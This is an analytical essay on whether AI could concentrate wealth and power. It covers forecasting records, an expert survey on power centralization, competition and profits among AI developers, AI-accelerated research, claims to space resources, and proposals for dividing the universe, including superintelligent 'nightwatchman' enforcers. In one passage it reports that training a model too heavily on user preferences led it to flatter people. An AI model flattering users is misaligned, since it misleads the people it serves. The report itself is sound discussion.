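Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, though some people dismiss these scenarios as more AI hype. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

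Todd expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics. It reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

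Other checks found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts for that year were mostly close to the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews predictions that 352 AI experts made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and concludes that the experts neither underestimated nor overestimated the pace of progress.

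People seem to be too sure of themselves, whichever way they lean. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini reports asking readers for ranges that they were 90 percent certain would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy have a different record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. AI learned to read scans, and Hinton thinks the US government has approved about a hundred systems for it. But cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and radiologists do much besides reading them. Hinton now calls the prediction "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong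 About What AI Would Do* (2026).

Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, while those who predicted that it would transform the world have not been right so far. Todd also reports that, as most forecasters expected, AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The record therefore supports the assumption that machines will be able to do most work, but provides very little evidence about who will own them.

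A century is also 67 times as long as 18 months. Todd noticed that his early forecasts were too slow and had corrected the mistakes by the end of 2025, but nobody can get that kind of feedback on a forecast about galaxies. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old forecasts of ten years or more but mostly could not, often because they were too vague to score. Muehlhauser also complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few anecdotes, as Epoch AI's argument does with rockets and satellites.

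If AI keeps advancing faster than people expect, as it has recently, the struggle over who owns it could take place within the lifetimes of today's shareholders. But whether anyone's descendants then keep a galaxy depends on institutions lasting for thousands of years, and 18 months of test scores are no evidence of whether institutions will last that long.

### What 272 experts thought about concentrated power

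*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

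For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They scored each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and then assuming practical and affordable precautions.

One of the risks was "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups and its benefits are shared unfairly. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 of the top three risks. The experts gave it an 18 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and an 11 percent chance with precautions. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included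 this one. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8 percent.

The 18 percent is not the chance that a few people will own almost everything. A loss of $100 billion is only about a tenth of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in July 2026. One expert was thinking of large firms putting so much pressure on AI start-ups that their investors and creditors lost up to $10 billion, a loss that counts as severe but not catastrophic, while others may have imagined a dictatorship.

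The estimates may also be too high. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in this risk, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, so it doesn't correct for any error they share.

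Still, the survey makes it harder to dismiss concentrated power as a worry only for people who speculate about galaxies. Its questions covered only five years, and some experts commented on personal data, government surveillance and access to computing power. People can worry about these without accepting the long chain of assumptions that Krier objects to.

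## Whether a few developers can keep their lead and their profits

Investors can already look for signs that a few AI developers are staying ahead and making money from their lead. The developer with the best model may still make no profit if rivals sell something almost as good for what it costs to run. Customers who don't bother to switch may also let a developer make large profits from an ordinary model.

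Researchers disagree about whether competition among AI developers will last. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find fierce competition, but also several forces that could leave one or two firms in control. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect the competition to last.

### One training bill, many customers

A developer has to pay to train a model before it can sell it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Once a model is trained, the developer can copy it onto any number of machines, and each answer uses only a little chip time and electricity. The same model can edit letters, check computer code and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the cost of training across many markets.

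Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, this means C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm supplying Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms supplying the same Q answers between them spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model.

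AI fits this definition, but Goldstein and Salib reply that F matters only relative to the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to answer users' questions, and $13 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2025. On those figures, customers paid $8 billion more than their answers cost to produce, enough to cover eight training runs. If training had cost $4 billion, the same $8 billion would have covered only two.

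The number of firms that can survive therefore depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year. They also expect the market to grow as models improve, but say it is unclear whether it will grow faster than training costs.

### What a price war shows

GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models would be expected to prefer the leader's only 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition,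 in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit.

A price war can lead to monopoly, although Goldstein and Salib take falling prices as evidence against it. If prices cover only running costs, nobody earns back the cost of training, and firms drop out until the survivors can raise prices. Korinek and Vipra describe this happening to many digital platforms after the early 2000s, when years of new entrants and heavy losses ended in a shake-out that left one or a few firms with large profits. They see a possible early sign of the same process in AI in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other start-ups.

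Fierce competition today therefore fits both accounts. They differ on whether new firms could still enter the market after some competitors had dropped out and the survivors had raised their prices.

### How cheaply rivals can follow

Goldstein and Salib think new firms could compete with the leading developers, because a model that is nearly the best costs much less to build than the best one. They say the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. They also say that large improvements need enormous increases in computing, so a firm that spends much less gets a model that is only a little worse.

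Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research it did to find its method. They reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's method.

DeepSeek released V3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib say open-weight models catch up with the leaders' models after about six months, so a leader can charge high prices only for what open-weight models cannot do yet. They think a short period of high profits may even be useful, because it rewards the developer for pushing ahead. Their source for the six-month figure dates from late 2024, so it is weak evidence about the current gap.

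Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation, and they can hire people who know how the leader works, although Korinek and Vipra note that followers have to pay extra to lure these people away. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

But the argument from falling costs is incomplete. Although any particular model gets cheaper to match, staying a fixed time behind the leader gets more expensive if the leader keeps spending more. If today's best model costs $1 billion to train, the leader's training costs triple each year, and the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, then a developer that stays one year behind would spend about $350 million to match today's model next year and about $1.1 billion to match its successor the year after.

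| What a follower wants to build | Cost now | Cost in one year | Cost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match for today's best model | $1 billion | $350 million | $125 million |
| A model one year behind the leader | $115 million | $350 million | $1.1 billion |
| A model six months behind the leader | $340 million | $1 billion | $3.2 billion |

Goldstein and Salib point out that at any moment the follower pays far less than the leader. But within two years, a firm that wanted to stay a year behind would be paying more than the leader pays today, possibly for a model it gave away. Some firms have a reason to do this. Meta, for example, makes its money from advertising, so giving its models away did not hurt its main business. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, but that depends on whether companies like Meta, or governments, remain willing to pay for it.

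### Users and their data

Popular products can improve by learning from their users, which might make an early lead permanent. According to both papers, this matters less for AI models than for social networks. Goldstein and Salib explain that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Developers therefore compete to invent good practice problems, and records of users' conversations help little with this. OpenAI even found that training a model too much on users' preferences led it to flatter people.

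Data could matter more as AI agents take over whole jobs. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large firms could use private data to build better agents, attract more customers with them, and so collect more data. Large firms could also afford to run more agents at once. But the paper points out that cheap agents might instead let a start-up do work that used to need a large staff. Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI might have to learn some trades, such as an electrician's, by watching real work, though they doubt that the volume of data would be the limiting factor for developers.

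Habit may keep customers loyal even without better data. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that people had been willing to switch platforms when they saw something that worked better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was talking about customers coming to Google and gave no figures.

### The same few companies

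Google's history is better evidence about how long a lead lasts. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had more money and computing power than almost anyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, July 2026) reported that none of Google's models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A DeepMind employee said Google had neglected coding agents while defending its search business from ChatGPT. In August, an engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company was having "a big internal debacle".

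By the end of November, Google had released four new models and was again competing with the best. Its parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Money probably helped Google catch up, although it had not kept Google in front, and very few companies can spend that much.

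The four highest-ranked developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib named the same four in 2026, with some doubt about xAI. Their order keeps changing, but new developers rarely join them. So far the evidence suggests that a small group can keep its lead over everyone else, but there is much less reason to think that any one developer can stay ahead of the others in the group.

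### Who gets the money

Anthropic's accounts give unusually detailed evidence of whether such a position is profitable. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs, was about $1.8 billion, or 11 percent of revenue. The company also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year. About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes and other claims held by investors became more valuable as Anthropic did.

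An 11 percent margin is well above what Bertrand competition would leave and well below what a secure monopolist could earn. It is hard to infer much more from the margin, because it depends on how much a fast-growing developer chooses to spend on its next model.

Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future, among many, in which profit margins are much lower. By 2045 the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year, and four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it. Each has $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition holds margins to 1 percent, about what American grocers earn. Each company therefore earns $100 billion a year in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profits today, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

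The result does not depend much on the 1 percent. At Anthropic's 11 percent, the four companies would together make $4.4 trillion, still less than 1 percent of world output. To come to own most of the world, AI developers would have to sell a far larger share of what the world produces, or own much of the machinery as well.

#### Chips and cloud computing

Chip suppliers may take much of the profit from AI. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips at the end of 2023, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that it controlled 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Goldstein and Salib leave chip markets out of their main argument, but they agree that these markets look more concentrated than the market for models and that a chip monopolist could capture the gains from AI, though AMD, Intel and Google are trying to end Nvidia's dominance. Open-weight models do not remove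 the dependence on chip suppliers, since anyone who downloads one still needs chips and engineers to run it.

Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Mowshowitz cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

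Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67 billion a year, so it could just about pay without further growth, but would have little left for anything else. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If sales keep growing quickly, the contracts will be a bargain because they secure chips that rivals also want, but Anthropic will still owe the money if a cheaper model takes its customers.

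Google supplies Anthropic and also competes with it, so Google gains from Anthropic's growth even when it loses customers to Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company in this position could cut off the developer that depends on it or impose worse terms on it. Barnett (2026) sees little reason for antitrust action yet, because the large platforms compete with one another as well as with specialised developers. Anthropic spreads its contracts across several suppliers, which gives it some protection and helps it bargain over prices, but the money still goes to companies that own data centres.

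### Whether AI is already widening the lead

Developers can follow the leader successfully only if they move at roughly its speed. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could stop them from keeping up, if the leader's private models are better than theirs and speed up its work on the next ones.

Two reports from late 2026 appear to disagree about whether this has begun. In October, Google DeepMind surveyed 12 of its senior managers and specialists and found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, according to the Russian news story *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person's corrections. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working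 out why training had gone wrong.

In November, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic had been making progress about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

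The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, based new forecasts on METR's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and that it attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research five months earlier than AI 2027 had predicted. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even the most bullish of them previously gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

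The two reports conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind tracks its models with an index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month after. That is 30 percent faster, at the bottom of METR's range. The difference was not statistically significant, so DeepMind's data do not establish whether progress sped up. DeepMind attributed its newest model's especially high score to extra money and chips. A month later, Kavukcuoglu credited AI self-improvement for some of the company's recent gains.

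METR also had information about unreleased models that outsiders lack. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Both reports have weaknesses. Twelve managers' opinions are a poor measure of research speed. METR relies on scores in well-defined tests, works at Anthropic only by permission, and could not publish the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is very uncertain by how much.

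A difference in speed between the two companies would matter more for competition than how fast either one progresses. Suppose two developers start level, and one progresses at twice the old pace and the other at 1.3 times. After a year, the first will have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the second about 16, and the second will need another six and a half months to reach where the first is now. After two years, it will need another 13 months. The lead would grow steadily even without an explosion. If both progressed at twice the old pace, neither would gain on the other. Nobody has yet measured two developers in the same way, so we don't know whether their speeds differ.

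Anthropic does not seem to regard its position as secure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus also says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

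Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If rivals could copy the method by reading about it, the advantage depends on keeping the method secret, and any employee who leaves for a competitor could reveal it.

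### What slowing down would do to a leader

During METR's investigation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but according to the prospectus, it will not slow down alone. Refusing to do so makes commercial sense, because a leader that stopped alone would lose its lead within months if its followers are about six months behind.

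If all developers slowed down together, the effect on the leader's advantage would depend on the rule. Suppose a follower needs six months to match the leader's best model. If both work at half speed, the follower needs a year, and the leader can charge high prices for twice as long. A fixed ceiling on ability would shrink the lead, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. A limit on using AI for research would also shrink a lead that came from using AI to speed up AI research.

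Rules that require expensive testing would favour large developers. A $100 million safety assessment would be a small expense for a company with $131 billion, but it would nearly double costs for the follower in the table, which spends $115 million on a model. An agreement that did not cover some developers would instead help those developers, if they could get enough chips.

According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI would test models on it after their initial training. If Goldstein and Salib are right that reinforcement learning now matters most, a developer that was better at it could keep pulling ahead while staying within a perplexity limit.

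Korinek and Vipra suggest remedies that would shrink a lead more directly. Governments could make leading developers share their research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. But this would also spread whatever makes the models dangerous, which is the other reason McCandlish gave for the redactions. Measures that make AI safer may therefore leave more power with whoever is ahead. This does not show that developers propose such measures to keep that power, but governments would be unwise to let the leaders choose the rule alone.

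### Signs of a lasting lead

It would be more useful to record how long each new model stays unmatched, and how far the price of equally good answers then falls, than to record which developer is first on tests. A developer can be first on every test and still have rivals a few weeks behind. Goldstein and Salib's account implies that rivals catch up after around six months and that the price falls steeply each time. If the delay grew to nine months and then to 15 over successive models, the feedback loop would be a likely explanation, especially if the rivals had as many chips as the leader.

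METR could test this more directly by repeating its study at a second developer, using the same tests and including unreleased models. Similar speed-ups at both would suggest that AI was helping the whole industry, while a large difference that lasted a year would suggest that one company was pulling ahead.

The most useful measure of a developer's profits is what remains after it has paid for its next model. A margin of 11 percent in one quarter could disappear with the next training run, but a margin of 30 percent for several years, while training bills kept tripling, would mean the developer had something its rivals could not copy. If cloud and chip companies raised their prices whenever developers' sales grew, a developer might keep its lead for years while its suppliers took most of the money.

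If another start-up reached the top three in 17 months, as xAI did, the high cost of training would not yet be keeping newcomers out. If no start-up did, one of the current leaders gave up, and the others then raised their prices, the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra describe would probably have begun.

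## Whether the resources of space can be claimed and held

A developer that kept its lead and its profits for decades would still own only things on Earth, which are a tiny part of what there is to own. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, for example, because it blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, while the light at that distance has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres.

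Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, says that capturing all of the sun's energy could raise output a billionfold if raw materials did not run short. Even a company with only 0.1 percent of the sun's energy would have about two million times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

### Davidson's argument about new resources

Davidson's main argument that one country could outgrow the rest relies on growth that keeps speeding up. He also describes a second route, in which a country uses a temporary lead in technology, wealth or weapons to take the unclaimed resources of the solar system. It would then control more than 99.9 percent of all resources, and could plausibly go on to control everything beyond the solar system.

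Davidson does not know whether a modest economic lead would let a country claim nearly all of the resources of space. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of them, especially if the others realised that a country holding everything could dominate them. But it might still get more than 90 percent, either by convincing the others that it would respect their sovereignty or because being first was such a large advantage.

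Even dividing space in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it runs out of things to invent, the others will catch up, and its share of output will fall. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system by then, it will keep that territory even after they catch up.

### What being first is worth

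Whether the resources of space can be claimed and held depends largely on how fast industry there could copy itself. Suppose two countries send out equally good self-copying factories of the same size, which multiply until they have used all the material worth having. If each country's factories double in number every T years and one country starts h years earlier, it will have 2^(h/T) times as many as the other.

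| Time the factories take to double | Leader's share after a six-month head start | Leader's share after a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 52% | 57% |
| One year | 59% | 80% |
| One month | 98% | Over 99.99% |

In Davidson's proportional case, two countries start on the same day, and the one with 60 percent of world output sends 60 percent of the factories and ends up with 60 percent of the resources. This assumes that both countries' factories double at the same rate. Growing from a million tonnes of machinery to the mass of Mercury takes about 48 doublings, so if two countries start with equal amounts of machinery and one country's factories take 10 percent longer to double, the other country ends up with about 95 percent of the resources.

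The best-known plan for such a project comes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 study of how to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. The mining takes 31 years, and 99 percent of the material comes in the last four. A rival four years behind on the same schedule would have mined about 1 percent as much material when the leader finished.

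However, a rival could catch up early on by spending more. If the leader began with $500 million worth of machines and they multiplied 80-fold in four years, the rival would need $40 billion worth to catch up. That is about a fifth of what Alphabet expected to spend on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. The rival would have to notice the leader's project in time, but a project this large would be hard to hide. The rival would also have to build and launch its machines quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts the cost of launching a kilogram at less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, down from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle, and reports that SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Launching a million tonnes would cost $1.5 trillion at $1,500 per kilogram and $10 billion at $10 per kilogram.

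A long head start in space alone also seems unlikely. Anyone with self-copying factories could use them on Earth first, and rivals with the same technology would have strong reason to start at once. A country that was years ahead in space would therefore probably be years ahead on Earth already.

Besides growing quickly, a leader could shoot down its rivals' rockets or fill the orbits around Earth with debris. Steer warns in *Why current space race could turn fatal* that a war in space, even one fought with today's weapons, could make orbits unusable. Losing those orbits would hurt the leader less if its factories were already on asteroids and no longer needed supplies from Earth. A leader could also shade its rivals' solar collectors by placing its own closer to the sun. Rivals could respond by moving theirs closer still, until the heat became too much for the machines.

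If distant sites are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first will probably keep them. This would protect small owners as well as large ones, so a country that reached an asteroid first might hold it against a much richer neighbour. Defence is probably easier between stars than within the solar system because the distances are much greater. Light takes eight minutes to get from the sun to Earth and more than four years to reach the nearest other star.

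### What space law allows

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim sovereignty over any part of space or appropriate it in any other way. The treaty also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military activity on the Moon and other bodies. Steer thinks the treaty is best read as a constitution, a set of broad principles that need detailed rules to supplement them. Countries have agreed on very few of those rules.

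Some national laws cover space mining. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty there. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding American-led agreement, likewise state that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 countries that have signed the Accords and 13 that have joined the International Lunar Research Station, a rival project led by China and Russia. Only five countries have landed on the Moon.

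A mining firm would therefore own the ore it extracts but not the ground it came from. None of these laws limits how much a firm may take, so it could own all of an asteroid's material by mining it until nothing was left. But they give the firm no right to keep competitors away from the part it has not yet mined.

Some lawyers argue that the treaty's ban covers only countries, so a firm could claim land on the Moon. But the claim would mean little unless a state enforced it, and a state that did so would be treating the Moon as its own territory. The owner of a Dyson swarm would not need to own any land, because it would own the collectors just as satellite operators own their satellites. The treaty's drafters were not thinking about one owner collecting most of the sun's light.

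A regulator can already let one firm occupy a great deal of orbital space. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to put up to a million satellites carrying AI data centres into low orbit. That is about 80 times the number of active satellites there now, according to *The Orbital Enclosure*, a Common Dreams opinion piece against the decision. The licence lets SpaceX operate the satellites for 15 years. It doesn't give SpaceX ownership of the orbits, but a million satellites would leave less room for anyone else.

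Better rules may be slow to arrive. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a series of six meetings on space resources that a United Nations committee on space began in September 2026. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On 3 November, President Trump declared that American citizens had a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law. The declaration contained no new programmes or instructions to agencies, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026).

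Countries can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. The Blaze's *Trump’s space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (2026) argues that the United States should leave because the riches of space will go to whoever can defend them.

That might prove true whatever the treaty says. SpaceNews' *Frontier Justice* compares space to the American West, where courts were far away, land titles were in dispute and people took what they could. For now the comparison somewhat understates the power of the law, because governments can easily punish space companies, which launch from national territory, need licences and keep their money in banks. A government would have much less power over a firm whose factories in space no longer needed anything from Earth.

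### How *AI 2040* would divide the universe

The last part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* covers what should happen to space. In the scenario, while the United States and China delay superintelligence, they publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and confine AI-driven growth to zones that both countries can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the reason for these limits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to the Chinese one within ten years. Without the limits, one country might be able to take the solar system before anyone had agreed how to share it.

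Once superintelligence arrives, it helps governments plan the settlement of space. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance give the details. Alexander says the team kept them out of the main text because a discussion of which kind of auction to use for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, everyone gets tickets to a share of the universe and may sell them. Some people buy other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI turns into permanent rights over cosmic resources. The plan also reserves 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing resources in stages: 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on.

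One unusually explicit account holds that people who own AI shares could come to own galaxies by selling the shares and buying tickets for galaxies. The price would matter a great deal. The universe within reach contains roughly as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, and everything people own on Earth is worth about $500 trillion. If buyers spent all that wealth on all the galaxies, they would pay about $25,000 for each Milky Way's worth of matter.

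A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's online announcement, estimated that each person would get about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which is two galaxies, or $50,000 at the price above. The reader doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Few people in the scenario would need the cash, because a public dividend has already made everyone rich, though many people would gladly take $50,000 today. If galaxies did sell for a few hundred dollars each, a later government could easily decide that the auction had been unfair and cancel the sales.

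The same reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Others replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and that no group of settlers would keep the same beliefs for billions of years. The second claim is less certain if settlers can tell their AIs to keep them faithful. One of the scenario's writers expected AIs to settle most such questions, including what counts as torture, but conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very hard.

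### The case against permanent inequality

In July 2026, an online critic called the scenario better than almost any future we are likely to get, but rejected the epilogue. The critic set aside the doubts in *On Owning Galaxies* about whether property would survive, and asked what a good division of property would be if it did.

People usually defend this kind of inequality by pointing out that even the poorest would be rich by today's standards, and that a tenth mansion adds little to anyone's life. The critic answers that more energy could mean a longer life. If people run on computers, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The person with one galaxy would still live for an extraordinarily long time, so how bad this is depends on whether a life that long keeps getting better as it gets longer. But it would be strange for how long someone can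 live to depend on what their ancestors owned in the 2030s.

The critic also worries that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement similarly argues against dividing space by bargaining power, because people would spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their position. An auction where people could bid with existing wealth seems to encourage the same behaviour. Rewarding altruists might not help much, since people could fake altruism.

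One of the critic's alternatives is to give everyone a share that they cannot sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. American law already treats most pension rights this way. In the 1990s, Russia instead gave citizens vouchers that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

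A ban on sales would prevent some trades that both sides wanted, and it might not keep ownership equal in practice. Most people would need somebody else's probes to reach their galaxy, and whoever supplied the probes could ask for most of what the galaxy produced. A ban on leases would also have to cover such contracts.

The critic also proposes allocating only what lies within 1,000 light years now, and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today. A mistake in the first round would therefore affect only a tiny part of the Milky Way. People might try to win later rounds by copying themselves, so the critic suggests counting all of a person's copies as one person.

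William MacAskill makes a more general case for waiting in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. The stars will still be there in a thousand years, but whoever expects to win has little reason to sign an agreement to wait, as with agreements to share power after AGI. Someone would also have to stop people from taking unallocated resources in the meantime.

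### An AI enforcer on every probe

No government on Earth could enforce the rules across the galaxy. If settlers seized a neighbouring galaxy, millions of years might pass before anyone else found out. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement for enforcing the rules locally. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

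The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would inspect large factories and computers, prevent anyone from building a rival, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Apart from that, the settlers could govern themselves.

This would address several problems besides theft. Without rules, settlers might burn much of the energy in their stars to outrace one another. Some might torture vast numbers of conscious beings. If physics allows it, one colony might set off a collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. With 100 billion settled star systems, even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in each would mean about 100 disasters.

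Nightwatchmen could also make distant trade possible. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run a project for someone in the Andromeda galaxy, who agrees to run a similar one there in return. If the partner in Andromeda cheated, the person on Earth would not find out for two million years. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both kept their promises.

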